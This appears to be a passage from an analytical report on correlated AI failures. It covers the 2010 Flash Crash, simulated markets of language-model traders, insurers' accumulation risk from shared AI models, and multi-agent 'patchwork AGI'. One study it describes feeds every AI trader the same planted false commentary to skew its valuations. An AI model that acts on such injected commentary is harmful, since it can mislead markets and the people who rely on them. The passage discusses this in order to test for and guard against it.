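The exchange's pause had the opposite effect because it applied to buyers and sellers alike. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that traders could submit, change or cancel orders during the five seconds but could not trade. This gave buyers time to return while nobody could push the price down further. The exchange then reopened with an auction to set a starting price. The pause protected only the E-mini, however, and the worst prices in individual shares came afterwards.

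The SEC soon announced individual trading halts for every stock in the S&P 500. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* gives the trigger as a price move of 10% or more within five minutes. Market-wide halts already existed, but the fall on May 6 was too small to trigger them. Kiplinger also expected the SEC to let trading continue within set limits around a stock's latest price, and the SEC approved such price bands in 2012.

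### Disputes about the cause

The official report didn't name the fund. According to CNNMoney (2010), the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The firm replied that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

The report's figures suggest that the fund's program was large enough to explain the shortage of buyers. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their positions sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and those who were adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales. Without it, sales would have been about 45,000, which is less than the number bought. But this rough estimate assumes that everyone else would have acted the same way, and some of the buyers probably came only because the price had fallen.

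High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before, from more than 15,000 accounts. They classed 16 of the most active accounts as high-frequency traders. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the fund's sale. The statistical relationship between their trades and price changes was also the same during the crash as before it. In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders hadn't caused the crash but had contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

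This result matters for testing automated systems. A regulator who had studied these programs on May 5 could have predicted fairly well how they would behave on May 6, but would have had no reason to expect a crash without also knowing about the 75,000 contracts and the lack of buyers.

A third explanation is that the connection between markets broke. Arbitrageurs normally buy from a large seller in one market and resell in others, which lets the seller reach buyers in those markets too. If they stop, as Menkveld (2017) explains, the seller reaches only local buyers and the price falls sharply. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive in *The Flash Crash*. Their explanation is compatible with much of the official one, because arbitrageurs could have first spread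 the fall from futures to shares and then withdrawn.

The US government later blamed Navinder Sarao, a British trader, for spoofing, or placing orders with no intention of trading. Researchers who examined the trading data thought it highly unlikely that his orders could have caused the crash, and found the earlier official account more consistent with the evidence.

### Seven language models and 64 scenarios

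The programs of 2010 followed fairly simple rules. A language model can read the news and weigh it against a share's value, so it might buy when simpler programs rush to sell. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, a study of simulated trading, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) found that whether models do this depends on what they read.

Ross and colleagues first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios with different combinations of mispricing, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and they averaged the answers. They then estimated how much of each model's trading was a response to mispricing. If a share worth $120 costs $100, buying it because of the $20 gap is corrective. Buying more because the price has been rising is part of the remainder, or residual.

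Two models' residuals were more strongly correlated when the models' average general capability scores were higher. This held for both MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences between their answers. Having the same developer made no detectable difference to the correlation.

The variance of a single model's residual was 0.021. Averaging over any number of models could not reduce it below about 0.010, by the same formula that applies to a fleet with correlated harm. Averaging even a very large group of models therefore reduces the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

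The reported p-values of 0.001 or less overstate the evidence that capability is responsible. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model is in six of them, so one unusual model can affect more than a quarter of the data. A better test would reassign the seven capability scores to the models in all 5,040 possible orders and count how often chance produces a relationship as strong as the one reported. The paper's text also mentions seven models, while its appendix lists eight. One of them, GPT-5.4 nano, ranks second from last on one measure of capability, MMLU-Pro, but third from the top on the other, Chatbot Arena.

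More consistent answers could also explain part of the result. If half the variance in each model's residual is random variation between runs, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.4. A stronger model that answers more consistently would then seem more similar to other models even if its reasoning were no closer to theirs. Averaging five answers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean more risk, because the floor is the correlation multiplied by the variance of one model's residual. If better models raise the correlation from 0.3 to 0.5 but halve the variance from 0.03 to 0.015, the floor falls from 0.009 to 0.0075. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that capability could affect both numbers, but they report one floor for the models as a group, so it doesn't show whether stronger models have a higher one. A residual also isn't always a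 mistake, since two traders may both be right to react to an analyst's view.

### A market that language models kept on course

The second experiment put the models in a simulated market with a single asset. Its true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to $90 after another third. The language models traded alongside "noise traders" that bought and sold at random, and a market maker quoted prices to both. Each market used only one model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Ross and colleagues ran each condition five times.

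The price followed the true value more closely as language models replaced noise traders. When every trader was a language model, the average pricing error was about $1.33 with Gemini, $1.69 with Haiku and $2.10 with Sonnet. Gemini scored lowest of the three on both measures of general capability, but it placed the largest orders for each dollar of mispricing. Ranking these markets by general capability would therefore have given the wrong order, but ranking them by how strongly each model responds to mispricing on its own would have given the correct one. Three models are too few to establish a rule.

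A trader who always buys below value and sells above it can still destabilise a market. In the simulation, the price moves each round by the average order times a factor d, which is larger when there are few other orders. If every trader orders k units per dollar of mispricing, the gap between price and value is multiplied by 1 − dk each round. With k = 1.5 and d = 0.2, a $20 gap shrinks to $14 and then to $9.80. With d = 1.4, the price overshoots, so a price $20 below value moves to $22 above it and then to $24.20 below it. These values of d are illustrative, and the calculation ignores limits on the traders' cash and shares. A tester can measure k from one trader, but d depends on the market and can change within minutes, as it did in 2010.

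### The same false commentary for everyone

In the third experiment, every language model received eight market comments each round. In one condition, the comments were generic and conflicting, and the models still priced the asset better than noise traders alone. In the other, every comment claimed that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high and told the models to trade on a lower estimate.

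When all the traders were language models, the false comments raised the pricing error to between five and seven times its level with noise traders alone. The share of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% with generic comments to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet with false ones.

This kind of shared input has a precedent. INSEAD Knowledge notes that share prices crashed briefly in 2013 after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House.

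The experiment shows that the models could be misled, but the size of the effect is largely a result of the experiment's design. If an asset is worth $100 and a trader believes the displayed value is 25–30% too high, the trader will value it at $77 to $80. A market full of such traders would settle at a price at least $20 too low, even if they reasoned perfectly from what they had been told. Their orders also count as wrong whenever the price is between the false value and the true one, because they are selling an asset that is already underpriced. The percentages therefore depend on the market price as well as on the models' judgement.

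Noise traders are a generous comparison because they don't read the comments and so couldn't be misled by them, whereas human traders might have been. The market also had no informed traders to profit from the mistake. If 40% of traders value the asset at $78, the other 60% know it is worth $100, and both groups respond equally strongly, the price settles at about $91. When the other 60% are noise traders, no one systematically pushes the price back up. A market with no informed traders is an extreme case, although real informed traders may lack the money or nerve to correct the price.

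Each condition had only three runs, although such a large effect is unlikely to be chance. A more important limitation is that every market used one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture of models would have done better. Ross and colleagues argue mathematically that mixing models can't remove errors that come from a shared source of information. That is correct if all the models believe the source, but if half of them had rejected the comments, that half would have acted as the informed traders.

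Some of the similarity between the agents came from the setup. Ross and colleagues note that all the agents started with the same cash and shares, so they hit their limits at about the same time. Real investment funds with similar rules may also hit their limits together, but this would happen whichever model they used.

### Following the crowd and thinking alike

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, report more reassuring results. They had language models repeat classic herding experiments, in which traders receive private information and can also see what others have done. The models relied mostly on their own information, so Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

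Their findings are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues because herding and correlation differ. A herding trader copies other traders. Two traders who never see each other's trades can still make the same trade if they run similar models on the same news. Suppose 101 traders each have a 60% chance of judging a share correctly. If their judgements are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same judgement, the majority is right 60% of the time, even without copying. Experiments that give each trader separate private information can't detect this problem.

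In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models usually kept prices near the true value in markets where human volunteers tend to create bubbles. But the models' final portfolios were more alike than those of human traders, which suggests less variety in the models' strategies.

Evidence on copying varies with the model and the prompt. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026), only Qwen, one of four models tested, was significantly more likely to switch to a strategy because it was popular. Its p-value was 0.04, but four independent tests have about a 19% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance alone. *Fin-Bias* (2026) found that models' investment ratings agreed more closely with human analysts' ratings when the prompt included them, often more than 90% of the time. If many firms gave their models the same analyst's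 report, the models could make the same trades even if they had no information about each other's trades.

*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that language models trading in a simulated market were more likely to sell an asset once it had risen above the price they paid, a well-known human bias. If many of them had bought at similar prices, they might all sell at about the same time.

In a discussion of Hansen and Lee's paper for the Dallas Fed, Liu points out that AI could increase or reduce herding, and that the effect on financial stability could also be positive or negative. Hansen and Lee's results illustrate this, because the models did herd when told to maximise profit, which is what most trading firms would tell them to do.

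### What central banks have said

Central banks have started to discuss these risks. Ross and colleagues cite a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system, to support the concern that firms with similar models will behave more alike and be harder to supervise. In the speech *Artificial Intelligence*, Barr (2025), then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, used two hypothetical scenarios to discuss what AI might mean for businesses and regulators.

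Investors were more worried about AI companies' share prices than about AI traders. WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025) reports that 30% of the Federal Reserve's market contacts named AI as a possible shock in the next 12 to 18 months. They worried mainly that enthusiasm for AI had driven up share prices and that a change of mood could cause large losses, which could happen even if people made every trade.

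The risk from AI traders depends on their share of trading, which figures on general AI use don't measure. In *AI, the Economy, and Financial Stability*, Jefferson reports that 37% of US adults under 65 used generative AI at work in August 2025, up from 33% a year earlier. Most of these workers don't trade for a living, and a single trading program can place more orders than thousands of people.

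### Testing one trader and testing the market

The single-model frame works well for the third experiment, because a test of one model could have found the weakness. A tester would only need to give the model a reliable estimate of value and eight comments that contradict it, then see which the model relies on. A developer could then train the model to check such claims, and every firm that used it would benefit.

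It works less well for the fund's selling program. Trading firms often test a program on past prices, but those prices don't change in response to its orders. In such a test, the program could sell 75,000 contracts without pushing the price down or prompting anyone to resell them. The test would be useful for showing what the program does in a given market, but it would leave out the program's effect on that market.

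A market-wide test would need many programs and would have to vary the number of other buyers, the news they share and the proportion that use similar models. That proportion matters as much as the model's quality, because a flaw that costs a small investor a little money could move the price if half the market had it. No single firm can run such a test with real programs, because each firm knows only its own.

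Regulators are better placed to do this because they can get account-level records, such as those the CFTC had and Kirilenko and colleagues used. With these, they could look for groups of accounts whose trades move together for reasons other than mispricing. Ross and colleagues recommend audits of this kind for AI models. Records of calm days might not show how the same accounts would trade after a new false report, so a regulator would also have to send test scenarios to the firms' models.

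Trading halts are useful because they don't require anyone to predict the cause. The exchange's pause in 2010 worked before anyone had identified the fund or the high-frequency traders. But a pause after a false report helps only if someone uses the time to check the report. If every firm reruns its model on the same report and gets the same result, the selling will resume when the market reopens.

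Since halts can't prevent harm that is immediate and irreversible, Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting how many firms depend on one model before a crisis begins. This would help with a fault in that model, but Ross and colleagues' results suggest that capable models from different developers may still trade alike. Much of the damage in 2010 was reversible, since prices recovered within about 20 minutes and the exchanges cancelled the worst trades. A halt would be much less useful if the programs had been sending payments that nobody could reverse.

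## How insurers add up AI losses across customers

Insurers use the term accumulation risk for the possibility that one cause, such as a common-cause failure in AI systems, produces losses for many policyholders at once. Because an insurer may have to pay for all of those losses, it has a strong financial reason to find out how many of its customers one failure could hit.

### One large loss and thousands of linked ones

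*Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts* (Financial Times, November 2025) reported that several large insurers wanted to exclude AI from business policies. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry most feared a single failure that caused many losses at once. According to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, he said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company whose AI agent had misfired, but not an upstream failure that caused a thousand losses. AI News' *AI is too risky to insure say people whose job is* (2025) gives the number of losses as 10,000, and AI Central's *The coverage gap* gives it as thousands.

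The size of each loss matters more than which number is right. Ten thousand losses of $40,000 each total $400 million, which the industry could pay by Kalinich's account, while the same number of losses at $4 million each total $40 billion.

Insurers can bear many independent losses because the yearly total hardly varies. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, $150 million covers the claims in all but about one year in a million.

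A fault at a shared supplier could also cost 3,000 of the customers $1 million each. If it has a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring each year, it adds only $3 million to the expected yearly cost, but the insurer needs another $3 billion to survive it. If investors want to earn 8 percentage points a year more on that money than on safe investments, the customers together have to pay $240 million a year for it, more than twice the expected cost of all the ordinary claims. The insurer could instead hold less money and risk failing if the fault occurs. EU rules require capital for a one-in-200-year loss, so a one-in-1,000-year fault might not change the requirement.

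Insurers normally limit their losses from any one event by spreading their customers over different regions, since a hurricane in Florida doesn't damage houses in Japan. This helps less with AI, because a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses in many industries and countries at once, as Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements. Insurers advertise several products as covering false outputs or stolen data, but none covers losses that add up across insurers when one foundation model fails. Leung and colleagues consider such losses the clearest new problem that AI poses for insurance.

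### What insurers have excluded

Most business insurance policies don't mention AI, so they may cover losses it causes by default. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, call this "silent coverage" and think it makes up most of insurers' exposure to AI agents. An insurer may have sold this cover to thousands of firms without charging for it or knowing which of them use AI.

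W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, responded with one of the broadest exclusions. It bars claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even if AI is only a minor part of the product. Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's* reports that it extends to products and services "incorporating" AI. Leung and colleagues list the exclusion for policies covering managers' decisions, professional errors and the handling of other people's money, and judge that it excludes 39 of their 55 threats. Read literally, it could leave a manager without cover in a lawsuit over a bad investment because an AI tool had summarised the accounts. Courts haven't yet settled how broadly such exclusions apply, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

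Other insurers can use standard wording that took effect on January 1, 2026. It excludes generative AI from general liability policies, which cover injuries to other people and damage to their property. Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms filed so far. Insurers may not use the exclusions right away, even if regulators approve them. AIG, for example, told regulators that it had "no plans to implement" its own exclusions immediately.

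Tom's Hardware reports that Chubb agreed to cover some AI incidents, but not events that could cause "widespread" incidents simultaneously. Chubb's exclusion is aimed at losses that add up across customers, so it is narrower than Berkley's, which also excludes a single firm's mistake.

Chubb's approach still leaves customers unsure whether a loss will be covered. Suppose a retailer's AI assistant quotes wrong prices and loses the company $300,000. The insurer might pay if the retailer had set up the assistant badly, but not if an update had caused the same mistake at 2,000 other shops. The retailer can't control or even observe how many others are affected. If the clause depends on what an event could have caused, the insurer might exclude one shop's loss because the flaw was in a shared model, even if no one else was affected.

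Some companies sell insurance specifically for AI, currently with limits of up to $50 million. That is low for a large company, but a thousand such policies could still cost insurers $50 billion if a single cause led to full payouts on all of them. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers exclude failures of upstream models for now. They acknowledge that this exclusion will cause disputes. If a hospital's AI tool recommends a wrong dose, the fault may lie in the model or in the way the hospital set it up, and without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell which.

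### When 5,000 claims are one loss

An insurance policy usually has a deductible, which is the part of a loss the customer pays, and a limit, which is the most the insurer pays. If these apply to each loss, the policy needs an aggregation clause to define when several claims count as one loss.

Suppose a software company's AI tool gives bad tax advice to 5,000 customers, and each claims $20,000 from the company, for a total of $100 million. The company's insurance policy has a deductible of $25,000 and a limit of $10 million per loss. If the claims count as separate losses, each is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If they count as one loss, the insurer pays the $10 million limit.

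If the claims were $200,000 each, the insurer would instead want them to count as a single loss, which would still cost it only $10 million. Separate losses would cost it 5,000 × $175,000 = $875 million, unless the policy also had a yearly limit.

Insurers face the same question when they buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Suppose the 5,000 claims of $20,000 come from 5,000 different policyholders of one insurer, and its reinsurer pays the part of any event's losses between $20 million and $100 million. If the claims count as one event, the insurer pays $20 million and the reinsurer pays $80 million. If they count as 5,000 events, the insurer pays the full $100 million.

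Other answers fall in between. Reinsurance contracts for storms often treat all the damage within 72 hours as one event. Under that rule, if a faulty model made its 5,000 mistakes evenly over six weeks, there would be 14 events with about $7 million of claims in each, and the reinsurer would again pay nothing.

Trout and colleagues recall that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. The usual tests of time and physical proximity are even harder to apply to AI, because one fault can cause losses in many countries over several months. They suggest that contracts specify what connects the losses, for example whether similar false outputs from the same bad dataset count as one loss. California's law also doesn't define a "single incident".

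Losses can also rise together without any shared event. Berninger, quoted in Actuarial Review, doesn't think language models hit a thousand organisations at once, but points out that AI might let an attacker who managed 10 attacks a week carry out 100. If the same share succeeded, the insurer would have ten times the claims. Because those claims would come from separate attacks on separate firms, reinsurance that pays per event might not help.

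### Adding up one upstream failure

Insurers who cover cyberattacks already estimate accumulated losses from scenarios. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, recommends the same approach for AI and notes that cyber insurers used it before they had a long record of claims. A small example shows the steps:

1. **List the insured firms.** The insurer has 10,000, each paying $20,000 a year, so it collects $200 million.
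2. **Map their suppliers.** Of these firms, 4,000 use software built on the same AI model.
3. **Posit an upstream failure.** An update makes the model misread invoices, and nobody notices for a week.
4. **Estimate the share of dependent firms affected and the loss at each.** Suppose 25% of them lose $500,000 each.
5. **Apply the policy terms to each firm and add up the payments.** With a deductible of $100,000, the insurer pays $400,000 to each of 1,000 firms, or $400 million in total.

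The share affected in step 4 has a huge influence on the result:

| Share affected | Firms | Insurer pays | Years of premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | $80 million | 0.4 |
| 25% | 1,000 | $400 million | 2.0 |
| 60% | 2,400 | $960 million | 4.8 |

The payment varies twelvefold even though the customers, contracts and loss per firm are the same. The insurer might still make a profit that year at 5%, but could go bankrupt at 60%.

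The share of customers an insurer should expect to have large losses at once depends on the kind of failure. Trout and colleagues report that most companies that build AI applications keep a rival's model ready as a backup. If the first model goes offline, their software can switch to the backup, and perhaps only 5% of firms lose much. If the model stays online but gives plausible wrong answers, nothing prompts the switch, so the share may be closer to 60%. The backup might also make the same mistake.

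Step 5 can also go wrong if the insurer uses only the average loss. Suppose half the affected firms lose $50,000 and the other half $950,000. The average is still $500,000, but the insurer pays nothing to the first group and $850,000 to each firm in the second, for a total of $425 million. If the policies also had a limit of $600,000, the total would fall to $300 million.

Mapping suppliers is difficult because a firm may not know which model the software it buys uses. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks how many AI agents depend on the same models, cloud companies and tools. They report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have more than 80% of the business market for foundation models, and that three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing services that AI agents run on. Two firms that use different models could therefore still go offline together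 if both depend on the same cloud company. EU supervisors have registers of the technology suppliers that banks use, but an insurer's customers come from every industry.

Even if insurers knew every supplier their customers used, they would miss some causes of losses across many customers. Trout and colleagues include court rulings among the sources of accumulation risk, because one decision that expands liability for AI mistakes could lead to claims against thousands of firms that share no technology.

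### The CrowdStrike outage

No AI failure has yet caused a large accumulated loss, so the best recent comparison is an ordinary software fault. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration file that crashed Windows computers around the world. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

Microsoft estimated that the fault affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Parametrix, which models losses from cloud outages, estimated that it disrupted about a quarter of the Fortune 500. It put these companies' direct losses, excluding Microsoft's, at $5.4 billion and expected cyber insurance to cover 10–20% of that, or roughly $540 million to $1.1 billion. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated that cyber policies worldwide would pay between $400 million and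 $1.5 billion. These were all early estimates rather than counts of claims.

The CrowdStrike outage affected less than 1% of devices but about 25% of large companies. One reason is that CrowdStrike sold mainly to organisations, and a company can suffer serious disruption when only some of its computers fail. If an insurer of large companies had used the share of devices in step 4, its estimate would have been too low by a factor of at least 25.

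CyberCube's highest estimate was nearly four times its lowest, even though the outage had already happened and its cause was known. An insurer estimating losses from a future AI failure has much less information.

Insurance covered only a small part of the loss, partly because many cyber policies pay for interrupted business only after a waiting period of several hours. A model that gave wrong answers for weeks would outlast that period. But the developer could replace the model on its own servers without anyone visiting customers' computers, so the repair might be much faster once somebody noticed the fault.

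### How large the risk is today

The most detailed recent work on this subject comes partly from people who would profit from more AI insurance. The lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI liability cover of up to $50 million. Other authors work for the insurers QBE and Generali, and three, including Kalinich, work for Aon. Researchers from universities and AI companies also contributed, and not every author endorses every claim. These commercial interests are a reason for some scepticism about the prediction that AI cover in the billions is achievable by 2030.

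Trout and colleagues nevertheless conclude that accumulation risk from AI is "currently low or manageable through exclusions". They argue that most deployments are still narrow and that the market is young. Attacks that could spread through many AI agents have so far been only demonstrations, and developers often quickly fix the weaknesses they exploit.

I think calling the risk "low" is very different from calling it "manageable through exclusions". An exclusion makes a loss manageable for the insurer by leaving it with the customer, so the loss to the economy is just as large. Exclusions also can't yet protect insurers from silent coverage, which Trout and colleagues say makes up most of insurers' exposure and is hard for them to see. If Trout and colleagues are right, insurers don't have the data to show that the risk is low. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that no large linked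 loss has happened so far.

Trout and colleagues also describe a possible catastrophe that causes about $100 billion in direct damage and reduces GDP by several trillion dollars. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, in Insurance Business, notes that this is a scenario, not a forecast. Most of the loss would come from people's reactions. Insurers would withdraw cover, businesses that need insurance would stop using AI, and the economy would slow. The precedent is the aftermath of September 11, 2001, when insurers excluded terrorism and some construction projects stopped because their loans required terrorism cover.

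Their own figures for 2001 suggest a much smaller effect. In 2026 dollars, they put the direct loss of life and property at $56 billion and the total loss, including lost output, at about $150 billion. The total was 2.7 times the direct loss, so at the same ratio a direct loss of $100 billion would mean a total loss of $270 billion. They reply that the US economy now depends so heavily on AI investment that a failure could set off a market crash. This is possible, but disappointing profits could cause the same crash without any accident. Insurers also wouldn't have to pay for most of the lost GDP, so an estimate in the trillions is a poor guide to how much insurance the industry needs.

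For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues consider a system like the US one for nuclear accidents. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry pays about the next $13 billion, and the government pays the rest. If the same amounts applied to AI, the government would pay more than 86% of a $100 billion loss. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* also recommends preparing a similar federal backstop.

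### Estimating events that have never happened

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make such scenarios more useful. One team writes detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process starts again with new stories.

The US terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. Its 2024 exercise asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta that contained radioactive caesium. The instructions gave the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, so each insurer could work out which of its customers were in the contaminated area. An AI scenario would similarly need to specify which model fails, how it fails, for how long, and which products pass the fault on.

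Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. In the simplest version of their model, events occur randomly at a constant average rate, and the expected yearly loss is that rate multiplied by the average loss per event.

Suppose AI outages that cost $1 billion have happened about once every ten years. Based on past losses alone, the expected cost is $100 million a year. Scenario writers then imagine a worse fault, with a one-in-200 chance each year and a cost of $50 billion, which adds $250 million. But a third kind of event, which nobody has thought of, has a one-in-500 chance each year and would cost $200 billion. It adds another $400 million, so the true expected cost is $750 million a year. The scenario raises the estimate from 13% of the true figure to 47%, but nobody involved can know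 how much is still missing.

Keeping the writers and underwriters apart is sensible because a vivid story can feel more likely than it is. Each added detail makes a story less probable. For example, a bomb on a particular corner at 11 a.m. is far less likely than a bomb somewhere in a US city. The underwriters therefore have to estimate the probability of the whole class of events that a story represents.

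Insurers also have to avoid counting the same event twice. Suppose one scenario is a faulty update and another is corrupted training data, each with a 1% chance per year. If half the cases of corrupted data reach customers as a faulty update, the chance that at least one of the two happens in a year is 1.5%, not 2%.

Carpenter and colleagues expect their process to reduce both complacency and exaggerated fear, but they accept that it can't remove the underlying uncertainty. Without past losses, nobody can check whether an underwriter's estimate of one in 200 should have been one in 20. Several underwriters might also agree because they have all read the same few studies.

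Trout and colleagues are more optimistic. They say nuclear insurers rated the risk of accidents remarkably well by the 1970s despite having little data. But those insurers could send engineers to inspect a limited number of reactors, which changed slowly, whereas an AI model may change several times during a one-year policy, and its users may connect it to new tools at any time.

Some numbers in an accumulation estimate are much more certain than others. Deductibles and limits are in the contracts, and claims for ordinary data breaches or professional mistakes give a rough cost for similar AI losses. Tests of a particular deployment can help show how much damage it could do. The share of firms affected and the probability of the failure are mostly guesswork. In the example with 10,000 firms, if the failure affects 5–60% of them and has a yearly chance between one in 500 and one in 50, the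 expected cost ranges from $160,000 to $19.2 million a year.

Insurers add up only the losses that someone can claim. So if AI software misses cases of sepsis and nobody connects the resulting deaths to the software, those deaths won't appear in any insurer's total.

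## General capability from many specialised agents

Insurers take the abilities of their customers' AI systems as given and ask what happens when many of those systems fail together. Connecting many systems might also give them new abilities. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear this way. It defines AGI as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans routinely perform.

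Most safety research assumes that one company will build AGI as one model, which it can test and correct before release. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead propose a "patchwork AGI hypothesis", in which general ability emerges from a network of agents that each lack it. They compare such a network to a company, which can do things no employee could do alone, and to a market, where prices combine information that no single trader has in full.

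If Tomašev and colleagues are right that general capability could emerge from a network of specialised agents, there might never be a finished AGI for a developer to test. Every model in the network could pass its own evaluation, and the network might have no owner. They worry most about networks that nobody intended to be an AGI, because someone who built one on purpose would have a chance to add safeguards.

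### Drexler's AI services

Tomašev and colleagues credit an earlier version of this idea to Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler preferred to think of AI systems in terms of the services they provide, such as translating a text or designing a machine part, and objected to imagining advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. His term "Comprehensive AI Services" describes a collection of services that together cover nearly every task. One of those services is developing new ones, so the collection can gain an ability it lacks even if no program in it is general.

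Drexler expected AI tools to automate AI research one task at a time, which might make AI improve very quickly. The improvements would be spread across many tools and developers, whereas in the older scenario one agent rewrites itself until it far exceeds human ability.

Drexler was more optimistic about safety than Tomašev and colleagues are. He thought that services with limited tasks and human guidance could do everything useful that a general agent could, so a general agent would offer "no compelling value". That prediction looks weak now that companies sell agents to customers who don't want to approve every step. But he also warned that AI services could help malicious people or make dangerous agents easier to build, and that more study was needed on how to prevent a group of services from behaving like an agent. Tomašev and colleagues take up that last problem.

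### A financial report by four agents

The main example is a financial report that takes four agents to produce. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and Agent D runs code to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary.

Agent C might find that revenue rose from $80 million to $92 million, and Agent D might then calculate growth of 15%. Agent A can include this growth in the report without being able to open a filing or run a calculation. According to Tomašev and colleagues, the group can do financial analysis even though none of its members can do it alone.

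However, these agents differ mainly in their tools. If Agent A could search, read filings and run code, it might produce the whole report alone. A tester could then discover the group's ability by giving one model all the tools. The hypothesis is more interesting if the agents also differ in skills that tools can't provide.

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that differences between AI agents would make groups of them better at scientific discovery than any single model. They rely on Hong and Page's mathematical result that a group with varied ways of searching for solutions can be expected to outperform a group of experts on sufficiently hard problems. When one member gets stuck, another with a different method may be able to continue.

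They don't think asking a model to criticise its own work achieves this, because the critic has the same gaps in its training data. A better team would combine models with different training data and internal designs. Their evidence comes from formal models and the history of human science, though, not from trials with AI teams. They also accept that AI companies still mostly build, rank and sell single models.

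### Whether the skills are uneven enough

The hypothesis depends on models being good at different things. Tomašev and colleagues call the current distribution of skills "patchy", because a model may solve doctoral-level problems and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy task. A network can work around this by sending each task to an agent that does it well.

How much combining models helps depends on whether their gaps overlap. Suppose a job needs ten skills and each of three models lacks three of them. The network has all ten skills if no two models lack the same one, but only seven if all three models lack the same three. Research on shared errors suggests that models from rival companies often have some of the same gaps.

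Tomašev and colleagues also argue that agents can't complete long tasks. They cite a finding that most models have a time horizon below three hours in software engineering. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The best models of 2026 have much longer time horizons. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its tasks don't give reliable values above 16 hours.

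The three-hour figure may still be true of most models, but the strongest ones matter more to a claim about where AGI will appear first. Longer horizons don't refute the hypothesis, because a model that can work for 16 hours on software may still be poor at other things, and better models also make better networks. But the hypothesis requires a network to be considerably more capable than its best member, which becomes less likely as that member's weaknesses disappear.

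### Whether specialists are cheaper

Tomašev and colleagues expect many specialised agents to exist because frontier models cost too much for most tasks. They argue that even if frontier models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still be slightly cheaper.

However, the total cost includes the cost of mistakes as well as the price of the model. Suppose a frontier model produces a financial report for $5 and gets it right 90% of the time. Four specialists produce it for $1 in total, but each does its step correctly 95% of the time, so the whole report is right about 81% of the time. If a wrong report costs the customer more than about $47, the frontier model is the better buy. The specialists are better for routine reports where mistakes cost less, or if someone can check their work cheaply.

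Cost could also lead organisations to use many copies of one model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can spread the huge cost of training a model over millions of copies. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, says that organisations usually build all their agents on the same model, because using different ones takes resources and gives up the benefits of standardisation. Copies can have different instructions and tools, but they don't provide the varied skills that the hypothesis depends on.

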